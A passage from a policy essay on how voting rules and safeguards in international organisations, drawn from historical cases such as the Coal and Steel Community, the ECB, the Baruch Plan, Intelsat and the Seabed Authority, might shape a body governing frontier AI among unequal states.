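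Posner and Sykes expect states with similar interests to accept lower voting thresholds, because they lose less when they are outvoted. Patient states should also accept lower thresholds, because they are more willing to take a loss now for later gains. A body of American allies could therefore decide by majority vote more easily than one that includes China.

Posner and Sykes think international organisations have bad voting rules mainly because nobody has known how to design a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests, and less because of great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a state buys votes at a total price equal to the square of the number it wants. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100, so a state can defend itself on the few questions it cares about most, but dominating every vote is very expensive. They concede that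 the idea may be too unusual for states to adopt soon. It would also favour rich states if votes were bought with money, though an AI body could avoid this by giving every member the same yearly budget of voting credits.

### What states have chosen

The political scientists Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton collected the founding voting rules of 266 of 334 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. For each one, they recorded the rule its highest body used for ordinary policy decisions. In Forethought's rounded figures, about 45 percent used majority voting with equal votes, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. New organisations have adopted weighted voting less often since the late 1970s.

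Blake and Payton then estimated what predicts the choice of voting rule, and found that the type of organisation mattered most. Being a bank or fund raised the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and being a commodity organisation such as OPEC raised it by 30. These bodies need the biggest lenders or producers, who can therefore demand extra votes as a condition of joining. In security organisations, by contrast, unanimity was 48 points more likely. Having a major power among the founders raised the probability of weighted voting by only 8 points.

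Organisations with more founding members were also less likely to require unanimity and more likely to use majority voting. For an organisation that was neither a bank nor a commodity or security body and had no major power among its founders, the chance of a unanimity rule was about 50 percent with five founding members, 25 percent with fifteen and close to zero above forty.

Each of the three voting rules suits some feature of frontier AI. The technology affects national security, which favours unanimity. A regime needs the United States and China the way a development bank needs its largest lenders, which favours weighted votes. If most countries join, the size of the body favours majority voting. Founders may therefore give different organs different rules, as the United Nations did.

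One problem with these figures is that Blake and Payton counted consensus as unanimity. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the two separately for 219 organisations. Consensus was the main rule in 27 percent of the bodies founded between 1945 and 1989 and in 60 percent of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Formal unanimity was the rarest rule.

The definition of consensus matters to a strong state because it varies between institutions. Some charters define it as the absence of any objection. The International Renewable Energy Agency counts a decision as consensus even if two members object. In the IMF's executive board, the chair declares a consensus once directors with enough weighted votes support a position, so the weights decide the outcome even though nobody counts them aloud.

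Weighted votes also seem to affect who benefits from an organisation. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) compiles records of contributions, votes and spending for more than 60 international organisations. High-income countries hold about 70 percent of IMF votes, and 67 percent of IMF lending went to countries that are closely aligned with the G7 and have only 6 percent of the developing world's population. At the United Nations, about 20 percent of the money went to countries aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council. The study treats this as a consistent pattern that may not be entirely causal. Still, weaker states would have good reason to worry about a body that handed out AI chips or model access by weighted vote.

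### When does an outvoted member comply?

No international police force can make a great power obey a vote it loses. Most analyses of voting assume that losers obey, but Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model voting without that assumption. In their model, an organization's members vote repeatedly on whether to take a common action. The action works only if every member takes part, which is roughly true of a limit on AI training that one large developer could undermine alone.

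Each member receives a benefit B if the action succeeds. Taking part costs supporters less than B and costs opponents more than B. A member knows its own cost but not those of the others, so the vote is also a way to find out how many of them would gain. An outvoted member complies if

C − B ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × U

- C is the cost of taking part for a member that opposes the action, so C − B is what it saves by refusing.
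- U is the average gain per decision that a member expects from the organisation in future.
- δ, the discount factor, is the weight a government gives to the next decision compared with the present one. It is lower for impatient or unstable governments, and for bodies that rarely decide anything.

If a member disobeys, cooperation ends for good. The right-hand side is therefore the value of all the future cooperation that it would lose.

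Suppose seven members with equal votes each gain 6 from an action they support and lose 7 from one they oppose. With four supporters and three opponents, the group gains 24 and loses 21, so acting is worthwhile. With three supporters, it would lose a net 10. A simple majority is therefore the best rule as long as everyone obeys. If each member is equally likely to be for or against any proposal, each gains about 0.77 per decision on average under majority rule. An outvoted member can save 7 by refusing, so it complies only if it values its future gains from the rule at 7 or more, just over nine times the average gain per decision. That requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.90.

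Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. For an outvoted member to comply, it must value the future at about 11 average decisions if action needs five votes, and at about 26 if it needs six. Fewer members lose each vote, but each loser still saves 7 by refusing, and the organisation acts less often, so there is less future cooperation to protect. This is why Maggi and Morelli find that the best rule is always either the most efficient majority, if members are patient enough, or unanimity, which nobody has a reason to disobey. In the example, unanimity brings members only about 6 percent of what majority rule would.

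Compliance also depends on the stakes of a decision. If an opponent stood to lose 30 instead of 7 from a rare proposal, it would comply only if it valued the future at about 39 average decisions. If members are moderately patient, the best arrangement in the model is unanimity for sensitive questions and majority voting for technical ones, which is roughly how the European Union works. An AI body with these rules could decide by majority how to report incidents or measure computing power, but would need every member's consent to lower a training limit.

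Supporters can also pay the members they outvote. If each of those members received 3, it would save only 4 by refusing, and about five future decisions would be enough to make it comply. But supporters would then have a reason to pretend to be opponents. If members care little enough about the future, only unanimity works, even with payments.

A leading power is harder to satisfy than this suggests. Maggi and Morelli assume that members choose the voting rule without knowing which side they will be on later, but the leading power knows that it will often have the most to lose in decisions on training limits. It also has a better outside option. If it could get 0.4 per period on its own, it would lose only about 0.37 per decision from a breakdown instead of 0.77, and it would comply only if it valued the future at 19 average decisions or more. The paper doesn't fully model such differences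 in power, but its conclusion suggests that the best rule would then sometimes give vetoes only to the powerful members.

In the model, an organisation can move from unanimity to majority voting as it grows and becomes more valuable to its members, but it can never move back. Weaker members could therefore accept a veto for the leading power at first and hope that majority voting later replaces it. The leading power can foresee this, so it would probably insist on a veto over changes to the voting rule as well.

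### Equal votes and unequal influence

A strong state may be able to accept equal votes because it gives up little by doing so. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, asked why the United States and the European Community were content with consensus in the world trade system, where any member could in theory block a deal. He argued that bargaining under consensus worked as "invisible weighted voting". The large economies learned from the negotiations what weaker members would accept, and the consensus made the outcome look legitimate.

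Steinberg's best example is the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks in 1994. Many developing countries disliked the new rules on intellectual property. The United States and the European Community put all the agreements into one package, joined the new World Trade Organization and withdrew from the old trade agreement. Countries that refused the package would have lost their guaranteed access to the two largest markets, despite having an equal vote.

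This evidence is mixed. Gould points out that the earlier Tokyo Round seems to have reflected developing countries' wishes better. Her data also do not show that consensus is more common where the United States is a member, though it should be if strong states had spread it for their own benefit. She finds more support for the explanation that democratic governments like consensus because it leaves no public record of votes, which lets them bargain in private and complain about the result at home. This secrecy is a disadvantage for a leading power that wants to use a body's approval to impress its voters, because approval is less convincing when nobody can tell which members supported a policy or what they got in return.

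Strong states can also change the rules by withholding money. *Reconciling power and equality* (2000) warns that large states with too few votes may take part less or work behind the scenes to undo the group's decisions. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, which threatened to cut American payments to the United Nations unless votes on its budget reflected members' contributions. The UN kept equal votes, but in 1986 the General Assembly endorsed making decisions by consensus in the committee that reviews the budget, which gave the United States much of what weighted voting would have given it.

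In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone described an informal bargain in the IMF. The United States had about 17 percent of the votes, but when a country of special importance to it needed a loan, it could sway the Fund through informal dealings with management, conducted with a good deal of secrecy. Other members tolerated this as long as it was occasional and the ordinary rules applied the rest of the time. On this account, formal rules can give weaker states more say than their power alone would, because the strong state does not depend on those rules in an emergency. The leading AI power might likewise accept equal votes on routine matters while expecting to have its way in a crisis, which is when other members would most want the rules to hold.

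A dominant state can also gain influence through an organization's staff, even without pressuring them. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith's *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (2021) presents an earlier model of expert staff, in which the staff want as many projects approved as possible and dislike losing votes. In the model, they recommend some mediocre projects because they know the dominant state wants them, and the other members accept this because that state's money also pays for good projects.

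As in the later model, the dominant state may leave if the staff become too expert. But if the staff can hardly tell good projects from bad ones, the weaker members gain too little to stay. The dominant state also does best with a large share of the votes, but not so large that it drives the others away.

By this reasoning, a leading AI power could accept equal votes and still keep control by underfunding the inspectorate or restricting its access to models. Seven members with equal votes decide very little if all their information comes from one member's companies. Weaker members should therefore care at least as much about who employs the inspectors and what they can see as about how many votes each state has.

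The charter of the Board of Peace combines equal votes with one person's control much more openly. President Trump proposed the board as part of his plan for Gaza, but the charter that reportedly accompanied the invitations in January 2026 describes a general body for resolving conflicts. According to Xinhua, each member state has one vote, but every decision needs both a majority and the approval of the chairman, who is Trump.

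In the seven-member example, this rule produces the same outcomes as weighted voting with a two-thirds threshold. Under both, a proposal needs the support of the strong member and at least three others. A charter can therefore formally give each state one vote while giving one state the same power as a member with 40 percent of the weighted vote.

The chairman's other powers go further than a veto. He invites members, makes the final decision on what the charter means and names his successor. Members serve for up to three years, but those that pay more than $1 billion in the first year get a permanent place. He can also remove a member unless two-thirds of the members object. In a body of seven, five members would have to object to stop him, so he could expel a critic whenever two states besides his own declined to object. Members might therefore hesitate to vote against him, even with an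 equal vote. They can leave whenever they like, but this protects them only if they don't need what the board provides.

### Protection that does not depend on votes

A strong state can also limit what other members can do to it, however many votes they have, most simply by giving the organisation a narrow mandate. The international technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were among the first bodies to use majority voting. Forethought attributes this to their limited authority and to the technical experts who ran them, who accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did. An AI treaty could fix the training limit in its text, require every party's consent to change it, and leave only definitions, reporting forms and test methods to a vote.

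A body with a narrow mandate to enforce a fixed limit in FLOP would control less and less, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. If members can adjust the limit by vote, the leading power has to trust the other members with its most important industry. A compromise would be a formula in the treaty that lowers the limit automatically as measured efficiency improves.

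Someone would have to do the measuring, which is a reason to have an independent technical staff. Germany accepted something similar in the European Central Bank, which has a narrow task and officials who may not take instructions from governments. Staff who answer to no member protect the leading power from a hostile majority and the other members from the leading power. But a strong state would worry about staff discretion much as it would about a vote, so it would probably want published criteria that leave little room for judgment.

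Courts can protect a strong state by striking down decisions that go beyond the treaty. They can also rule against it, but this risk may be smaller than it seems. Malis and colleagues cite research suggesting that judges in the world trade system sometimes avoided ruling against the United States, and that powerful countries have less to fear from retaliation by smaller ones. Because appointing judges to the WTO's appeals body required consensus, the United States was later able to block new appointments until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. An AI court would need a different appointment rule to prevent a member from doing the same.

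Sunset clauses, which end an agreement on a set date unless members renew it, limit how long a mistake can last. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its parties could extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. A leading power that feared being trapped in an AI limit would want the limit to expire unless that power agreed to renew it. Too short a term would be risky, though, because each side would spend the last months preparing to race.

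Emergency opt-outs let a member suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that trade agreements work better with an escape clause, provided that using it carries a penalty. Without a penalty, governments use the clause all the time, and if the penalty is too large, they break the agreement instead. In the numerical version of Maggi and Morelli's model, a member facing a loss of 30 complies only if it values the future as much as 39 average decisions. If it could opt out and lose only 5, it would need to value the future as much as fewer than seven.

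Letting members suspend an obligation works well if the obligation still achieves something when one member suspends it. For example, a state could delay an inspection of a military data centre for a few weeks, give its reasons and accept a closer inspection afterwards. Suspension works badly for a training limit, because if the state with the most capable laboratories suspends the limit for itself, the others have little reason to keep to it. Exit clauses raise the same difficulty, although they also protect weaker members against bad treatment.

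### Does equality survive the safeguards?

A weaker state could object that all this leaves very little of equal status. The majority would decide only minor questions, while the leading power could veto important decisions and would have several ways out if it disliked the result. Even safeguards that apply to everyone favour the strong, because a small country that suspends its obligations may face retaliation it cannot withstand, while the United States might face almost none.

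Defenders of safeguards can reply that the alternative is rarely a more equal regime. In Maggi and Morelli's model, majority voting is worth nothing if outvoted members will not obey, because cooperation collapses the first time one of them refuses. A leading power that expects to lose important votes will usually not join. Weaker members would then have an equal vote in a body that cannot limit the most capable developer, which is worth less to them than a modest say in a body that can.

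This reply is convincing for votes but much less so for constraints. Suppose the leading power can veto tighter limits, but the existing limits and inspections bind it like everyone else. It has more influence over future rules, but its companies still cannot exceed the limit and inspectors still visit its data centres, so the rules constrain all members equally. They no longer do so if the leading power can exempt its own laboratories or decide which inspectors may enter, even if every member has one vote.

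Weaker members could therefore concede a veto over new obligations but refuse any exemption from existing ones. The leading power might reasonably answer that it needs a way to respond if another state cheats or an emergency arises. A treaty could meet this concern by releasing all members from a limit as soon as one of them suspends it. The leading power could still escape a limit, but it could not keep its rivals bound by it.

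This would matter a great deal to China, which could resume large training runs immediately. The treaty would need to compensate countries with no frontier laboratory differently, for instance through guaranteed access to models or a payment from any state that suspends the limit.

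## What made dominant states accept or refuse equality in the past?

Dominant states have had to decide before whether to accept equal status in areas they cared about a great deal. France faced this decision over German coal and steel in 1950, and Germany faced it over its currency around 1990. The United States faced it over the atomic bomb, communications satellites and deep-sea mining. Some of these states accepted equality almost completely, but the United States has stayed out of the seabed regime for more than forty years.

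### Coal and steel: France gives up its control over Germany

After the Second World War, France, one of the powers occupying West Germany, wanted German heavy industry to stay small because no country could fight a major war without coal and steel. *European Integration as a Solution to War* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, 2005) recounts how France first tried to hold down German steel output and to send coal from the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to French mills. But in 1947 the United States demanded higher German output to strengthen western Europe and made Marshall Plan aid to France conditional on French consent.

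France still had a share in the International Authority for the Ruhr, which divided the region's coal, coke and steel between German use and export. Under CVCE's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), France, Germany, Britain and the United States had three votes each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each. Most decisions needed eight of the fifteen votes. France had less control than it seemed to, because it and its three small neighbours had only six votes together. The occupying powers cast Germany's votes at first, but according to the European Parliament's *From the Schuman Declaration to the Birth of the ECSC*, West Germany became a full voting member under an agreement of November 1949. It could then join Britain and the United States to outvote France and its neighbours by nine to six.

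Jean Monnet, the head of France's planning office, expected France's position to get worse. In a memorandum of 3 May 1950 (Monnet, *Memorandum von Jean Monnet*), he warned that West Germany wanted to raise its steel output from 11 to 14 million tons. He predicted that France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and France would give in, while French output stagnated or fell. Six days later the foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority that other European countries could join. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined, and the six countries signed a treaty in April 1951.

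CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) gave France and West Germany equal formal status. The High Authority had nine members, with no more than two from any country. They could not take instructions from governments, and they made binding decisions by majority vote. France, West Germany and Belgium each had two members at first, so the other seven members could easily outvote the two from France.

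A council of ministers had to approve some of the High Authority's proposals. According to the European Parliament's history, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted this council because they feared French and German dominance. Approval normally required four of the six governments, including at least one that produced 20 percent or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only France and West Germany produced that much, so the other four couldn't outvote both of them, but West Germany and three others could outvote France.

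France gave up a lot on paper, since an outside body now had power over its mines and mills. It also agreed to end the Ruhr Authority. A British Cabinet paper by the Foreign Office (1951) recommended dropping the limits on German steel as well, once the treaty was in operation. By then those limits exempted steel for Western defence, so they restrained German mills very little. In return, before the controls ended, France got West Germany to agree, with American help, to break up the largest Ruhr steel firms and their joint coal sales agency. Equal treatment started only after these one-sided reforms.

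French archives show the motive fairly clearly. *Balancing or integrating?* (Haroche, 2026) found that French diplomats had concluded by 1948 that they could no longer prevent Germany's recovery and that Germany might overtake France economically within a few years. One note urged action because "We are still the strongest". West Germany depended on the occupying powers at the time, but France expected to depend on German goodwill later. A simple German promise of future restraint was worth little, since France could not punish a breach once Germany was stronger. A common authority let France trade control it was about to lose for rules that might last.

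Suppose, with invented numbers, that control over German industry was worth 10 a year to France while it lasted, a common authority was worth 6 a year, and facing an unrestrained Germany was worth 2 a year. Over ten years, the common authority would be worth 60. If France could keep control for only two more years, refusing the authority would be worth 36 (two years at 10, then eight at 2). France would do better to refuse only if it expected its control to last more than five years.

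Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier argue that the European Coal and Steel Community bound a temporarily weak Germany so that its neighbours had no reason to attack it before it recovered. This explains why France wanted lasting rules, but not why it accepted the same ones as Germany. Haroche objects that only Germany had to hand over power for this purpose. His documents suggest that the United States and Germany would not have agreed without equality. A French official dealing with coal thought it very unlikely that the Ruhr Authority would get permanent powers unless the French industrial region of Lorraine came under the same control. German chancellor Konrad Adenauer welcomed Schuman's plan at once because it offered his country equal rights.

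France also expected some economic gains. Acheson (1950), in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*, reported that Monnet and French finance officials thought Lorraine's heavy steel industry would tend to become dominant once France and Germany competed on equal terms. However, perhaps 20 percent of French coal capacity would have to close.

Britain, then the largest steel producer in western Europe, refused to join. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier explain that its mills had much lower costs than those on the continent, and that London wanted an independent arms industry in case the Soviet Union overran its neighbours. France, by contrast, joined while its advantage was disappearing.

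The Community lasted its full fifty-year term, until 2002, although governments did not always let the High Authority use its powers. When coal piled up unsold in 1959, the High Authority asked the council to declare a crisis so that it could limit production, and the council refused. France was also unwilling to extend the arrangement to its army. It had proposed a European Defence Community in 1950 to avoid a separate German army, but its own parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954. Haroche argues that France faced dangers besides Germany, and that a common army would have left it less free to respond to them.

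### The European Central Bank: one vote each and a narrow task

Germany agreed to share control of its currency while it still had the most influence over European monetary policy. By the 1980s its central bank, the Bundesbank, in effect set interest rates for much of western Europe, because countries that tied their currencies to the German mark had to follow its decisions. France and Italy wanted a common central bank partly to get a say in those decisions.

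The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 provided for a European Central Bank. Its main decisions are made by a Governing Council, which consists of the heads of the euro countries' central banks and a six-member executive board. Article 10 of the bank's statute gave each member of the council one vote and normally required a simple majority. When the euro began in 1999 with eleven countries, there were 17 votes. The president of the Bundesbank and a German economist on the board had one each, together about 12 percent of the total, although Germany had provided about 31 percent of the capital paid in by the euro countries.

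Governments kept weighted voting for decisions about the bank's own money. When the council votes on matters such as the bank's capital or the division of its income among national central banks, each governor's vote is weighted by their country's share of that capital, and board members have no vote.

Germany gave up its control over interest rates in exchange for a central bank built much like its own. The treaty made stable prices the bank's main goal, barred it from lending directly to governments, and prohibited its officials from taking instructions. Changing these rules required the agreement of every member state. Karl Otto Pöhl, the president of the Bundesbank, chaired the committee of central bankers that drafted the statute. Equal votes were familiar to him because the heads of the regional central banks each had one vote on the Bundesbank's council, whatever the size of their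 region. Equal votes also fitted the idea that governors should serve the whole currency area, whereas weighted votes would have treated them as delegates of their countries.

Historians disagree about why Chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted a European currency union. In December 1989, a month after the Berlin Wall fell, Kohl told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the union went against German interests but that Germany needed friends. This suggests he wanted to reassure neighbours who feared a reunited Germany. But European governments had already set up the committee that planned the union, in June 1988, so reunification can't be the whole explanation. Andrew Moravcsik, in *The Choice for Europe* (1998), put more weight on economic interests, including German exporters' wish to stop the mark from rising against other European currencies.

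Germany's constitutional court, which approved the Maastricht Treaty in 1993, treated the European Central Bank's independence and its commitment to stable prices as essential. If these could substitute for greater voting weight, the bank's policies should have been acceptable to Germany. In the first ten years they mostly were, with inflation averaging slightly above 2 percent.

The debt crisis was a harder test. In May 2010 the bank began buying the bonds of indebted governments, despite public objections from the Bundesbank's president, Axel Weber. Weber resigned the following year, as did Jürgen Stark, the German on the executive board. In September 2012 Weber's successor, Jens Weidmann, cast the only vote against a plan for potentially unlimited bond purchases. He thought the plan came too close to financing governments, while the majority thought the bank needed it to do its job. Both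 sides appealed to the bank's mandate, so the mandate could not settle the dispute.

Weighted votes would not have helped Weidmann either. Germany then held about 27 percent of the capital paid in by euro members, so only a veto would have let it block a plan that everyone else supported. Stark's German successor on the board supported the plan, so nationality did not determine how members voted. The mandate and the bank's independence were a reasonable substitute for a larger share of the votes, but they protected Germany much less than a veto would have.

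Germany still did not leave or disobey. It came closest in 2020, when its constitutional court ruled that the European Central Bank had not properly justified a later bond programme and threatened to stop the Bundesbank from taking part. The European Central Bank then released documents, and the German parliament declared itself satisfied.

Governments later changed the voting rule because they worried that a council enlarged to dozens of voting governors would be too slow, and that its many small members could outvote the large ones. In 2003 they agreed to limit the governors to 15 votes and rotate them. The rotation began in 2015, when Lithuania became the nineteenth member. The governors from the five largest countries, ranked mainly by the size of their economies, share four votes, and the other governors share eleven. Board members always vote, and governors without a vote that month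 can still attend and speak.

Germany's governor has no vote on the European Central Bank's Governing Council one month in five. Since Bulgaria joined the euro in January 2026, there have been 21 national governors. Those from the large countries vote 80 percent of the time, and those from the smaller ones about 69 percent. The rotation slightly favours Germany, but it can still leave the largest contributor without a vote at an important meeting.

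### The Baruch Plan: international control by stages

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That June, Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to put the technology under international control. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium. Only this authority could research atomic explosives, and it would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

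Baruch also wanted fast and certain punishment for violations, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". All five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, would have lost their vetoes on this subject. Formally, this was one of the largest concessions to equality that a dominant state has ever offered.

This provision was a late addition. A few months earlier, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had produced a plan with help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that plan relied on transparency and cooperation, with less emphasis on immediate punishment. If a state had seized an atomic plant, the seizure would have warned the others, who could then have decided what to do.

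The timetable was much less equal than the final rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when an adequate system of control was working and the punishments were in place. The authority's charter would specify the stages, but Baruch gave no dates. One of the authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to let foreign surveyors in while the United States still had its bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned where the Soviet Union got its uranium.

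The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported Gromyko's proposal for an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Gromyko wanted the stocks destroyed within three months. Under this plan, the United States would have disarmed before it had much assurance that the Soviet Union was not secretly building bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes six months of debate in which neither side changed its position.

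The Soviet Union also objected to losing the veto. Kihss (1946), reporting from the meeting in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, wrote that the commission adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union had one ally among twelve members. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) is plainly sympathetic to Moscow, but it fairly points out that the United States had the majority. Both countries would have given up the same veto, but the United States had little need for it, while the Soviet Union would have had no other protection.

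Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many delegates who liked the speech privately called its veto clause "unrealistic". They had a point, because punishing a great power for building bombs might have meant going to war with it, whatever the voting rule.

American motives were mixed. Baruch told the commission that other countries might need several years to build a bomb, so the United States had a reason to seek lasting controls before its monopoly ended. But President Truman wrote to him in July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that support for international control was sometimes shallow or cynical, and that the American administration had given up any hope it had by mid-1946.

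A better timetable might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it failed for so many reasons that removing one would probably not have been enough. Soviet records collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin had also sped up his own bomb project after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

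The order of concessions would be a problem in AI too. The United States might offer to accept a training limit after inspectors had checked every data centre in China. China would have to reveal its facilities first and depend on the United States to limit its training later. Smaller exchanges, such as each country opening one data centre at a time, would reduce the risk. But the United States would keep some of its advantage even after it fully complied, just as American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after their government destroyed the existing ones.

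### Intelsat: from a majority to a capped share

The United States was much more willing to share control of communications satellites. In the early 1960s it had the rockets and technology to build a commercial system alone, but it instead organised Intelsat, an international body that owned and ran satellites for telephone calls and television. Forethought says that the United States gave up some control to get the publicity benefits of an international organisation. The political record supports this. In 1961 President Kennedy invited all nations to take part in a satellite system in the interest of world peace, and a year later Congress made international cooperation part of the Communications Satellite Act.

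But the United States also needed partners for practical reasons. In most countries the government ran the telephone service, and it could refuse to build a ground station or keep sending its international calls through undersea cables. The United States could have launched the satellites alone, but without partners they would have carried little international traffic.

The interim agreement of 1964 based votes on expected telephone traffic. This gave the United States 61 percent, western Europe 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together 8.5 percent. New members could take up to 17 percent in total, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could never fall below about half. Comsat, an American company, cast the American votes and managed the system.

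For important decisions, members first sought unanimity. If they failed, the United States needed partners with at least 12.5 percent of the votes, which meant that at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days, that requirement fell to 8.5 percent for budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of satellites, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had just enough votes to meet it. If those three sided with the United States, the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

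European governments accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. It required a conference on permanent arrangements, which ran from 1969 to 1971. By then the partners had experience, more countries had joined, and France and West Germany were planning a satellite of their own. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973.

| | Interim agreement (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
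|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61 percent at first, and never below about half | According to use, up to 40 percent |
| How important decisions passed | The United States plus 12.5 percent, or 8.5 percent on some matters after 60 days | Two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three members of the board |
| Could the United States block one alone? | Yes | No |
| Who managed the system | Comsat | An international staff, after a transition |

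With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still stop a proposal from getting two-thirds. But a proposal also passed if no more than three board members withheld their support, so the United States needed three other members to join it in blocking one. The agreements also created an assembly in which each state had one vote. It could not run the system, but it gave small countries a place to raise complaints. Members could also set up separate regional satellites after consulting Intelsat about technical interference and economic harm.

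The partners gained a lot over nine years, although they never got an equal vote on the board. American influence kept falling as other countries used the system more, and by the early 1980s the United States had roughly a quarter of the votes.

The United States had also tried to protect its position outside the voting rules. In 1965 the Johnson administration decided not to help other countries build satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. American rockets therefore gave it leverage, at least until Europe had a reliable launcher. In 1984 President Reagan opened the way for private American competitors to Intelsat, which itself became a private company in 2001. A strong state that gives up its majority in a common project can still weaken the project by supporting an alternative.

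Intelsat is the best example here of equality growing over time. The United States first joined on interim terms that gave it control, but the agreement required a later negotiation, in which its partners had more to bargain with. Making the first terms temporary helped, because the United States could have refused to renegotiate permanent ones.

### The Seabed Authority: better terms but no ratification

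States argued over equal voting power in deep-sea mining before the industry existed. In the 1970s, American and other Western companies were developing ways to collect metal-rich lumps from the ocean floor. Developing countries wanted an international authority to control mining outside national waters and share the income. They were in the majority and wanted each state to have one vote.

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created such an authority, with an assembly of all members and a council of 36. The United States voted against the convention. President Reagan said most of it was acceptable but rejected the mining rules, which limited production and could force companies to sell their technology to the authority's own mining business or to developing countries. He also thought the voting rules gave the United States too little influence. A future conference could also change the mining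 system, and the changes would bind all members once three-quarters had ratified them.

American negotiators got most of what they wanted in a second agreement, adopted in 1994. It removed the production limits, the compulsory technology transfers, and the procedure for changing the mining system without each member's consent. It also required the assembly to base many decisions on the council's recommendations. The states that paid the most towards the authority's budget got seats on a finance committee that decided important questions by consensus.

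The 1994 agreement kept one vote for each council member but divided the council into four chambers. One had four large consumers of the minerals, another had four large investors in seabed mining, and a third had four exporters. The developing countries elected to the council for other reasons made up the fourth. A majority of any chamber can block an important decision, so three states in a chamber of four could stop one that the other 33 council members supported.

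The agreement also guaranteed a seat among the consumers to the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect in 1994, which meant the United States if it joined. The 1982 text had reserved a seat for the largest consumer, which could one day have been another country. The United States still could not have blocked a decision without the support of two other consumers.

The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the Law of the Sea convention, which does not fit Forethought's claim that the United States stayed out because of the lack of weighted voting. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved the treaty in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. By 2012, 34 senators had declared their opposition, enough to prevent ratification. Opponents objected to giving an international body authority over American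 companies and to sending it some of the income from mining. Many also thought the United States already had the convention's most useful rights, such as free passage for its navy, without joining.

The United States also had an outside option. A 1980 law lets the government license American companies to mine the deep seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, including for areas that the Seabed Authority claims to govern. Companies may hesitate to rely on licences that most other countries do not recognise, but the option has made it easier for the Senate to do nothing.

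Better safeguards changed the American government's position on the seabed treaty, but they didn't get it through the Senate. An AI agreement could fail in the same way. But the seabed treaty didn't address a pressing danger, and nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially, so delaying it did senators little political harm.

### Which motives appear in which cases?

The table compares the reasons for accepting equality. "Lasting rules" means wanting to secure such rules before an advantage fades, a motive that Carvalho and colleagues found important in their trade model. "Reassurance" covers both Ikenberry's strategic restraint and a government's wish to look good abroad.

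| Case | Lasting rules | Need for partners | Reassurance | Main safeguard for the strong state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel (France) | Strong | Strong | Some | Independent High Authority and a court | Accepted equality with Germany |
| European Central Bank (Germany) | Weak | Some | Strong, though disputed | Fixed mandate and independence | Accepted equal votes on interest rates |
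| Baruch Plan (United States) | Some | Strong | Some | Kept its bombs until controls worked | The Soviet Union refused |
| Intelsat (United States) | Weak | Strong | Strong | A majority at first, then a large share | Accepted less control in steps |
| Seabed Authority (United States) | Weak | Weak | Weak | Chambers and a reserved seat | Signed but never ratified |

A need for partners seems to matter more than fear of decline. Fear of decline was the main motive only for France, whereas the dominant state had some need for others' participation in every case except the seabed, where the United States stayed out. But needing partners did not guarantee success. The United States could not control atomic energy without the Soviet Union, yet it failed to offer terms that Moscow would accept.

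None of the strong states relied on equal votes alone for protection. Germany cared most about what the central bank was allowed to do, and the United States let its share of Intelsat fall while it still controlled most of the rockets. Domestic politics also mattered more than theories of bargaining between states would predict. The French parliament rejected the defence treaty its own government had proposed, and the American Senate never voted on a treaty successive administrations supported.

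### How close are these cases to frontier AI?

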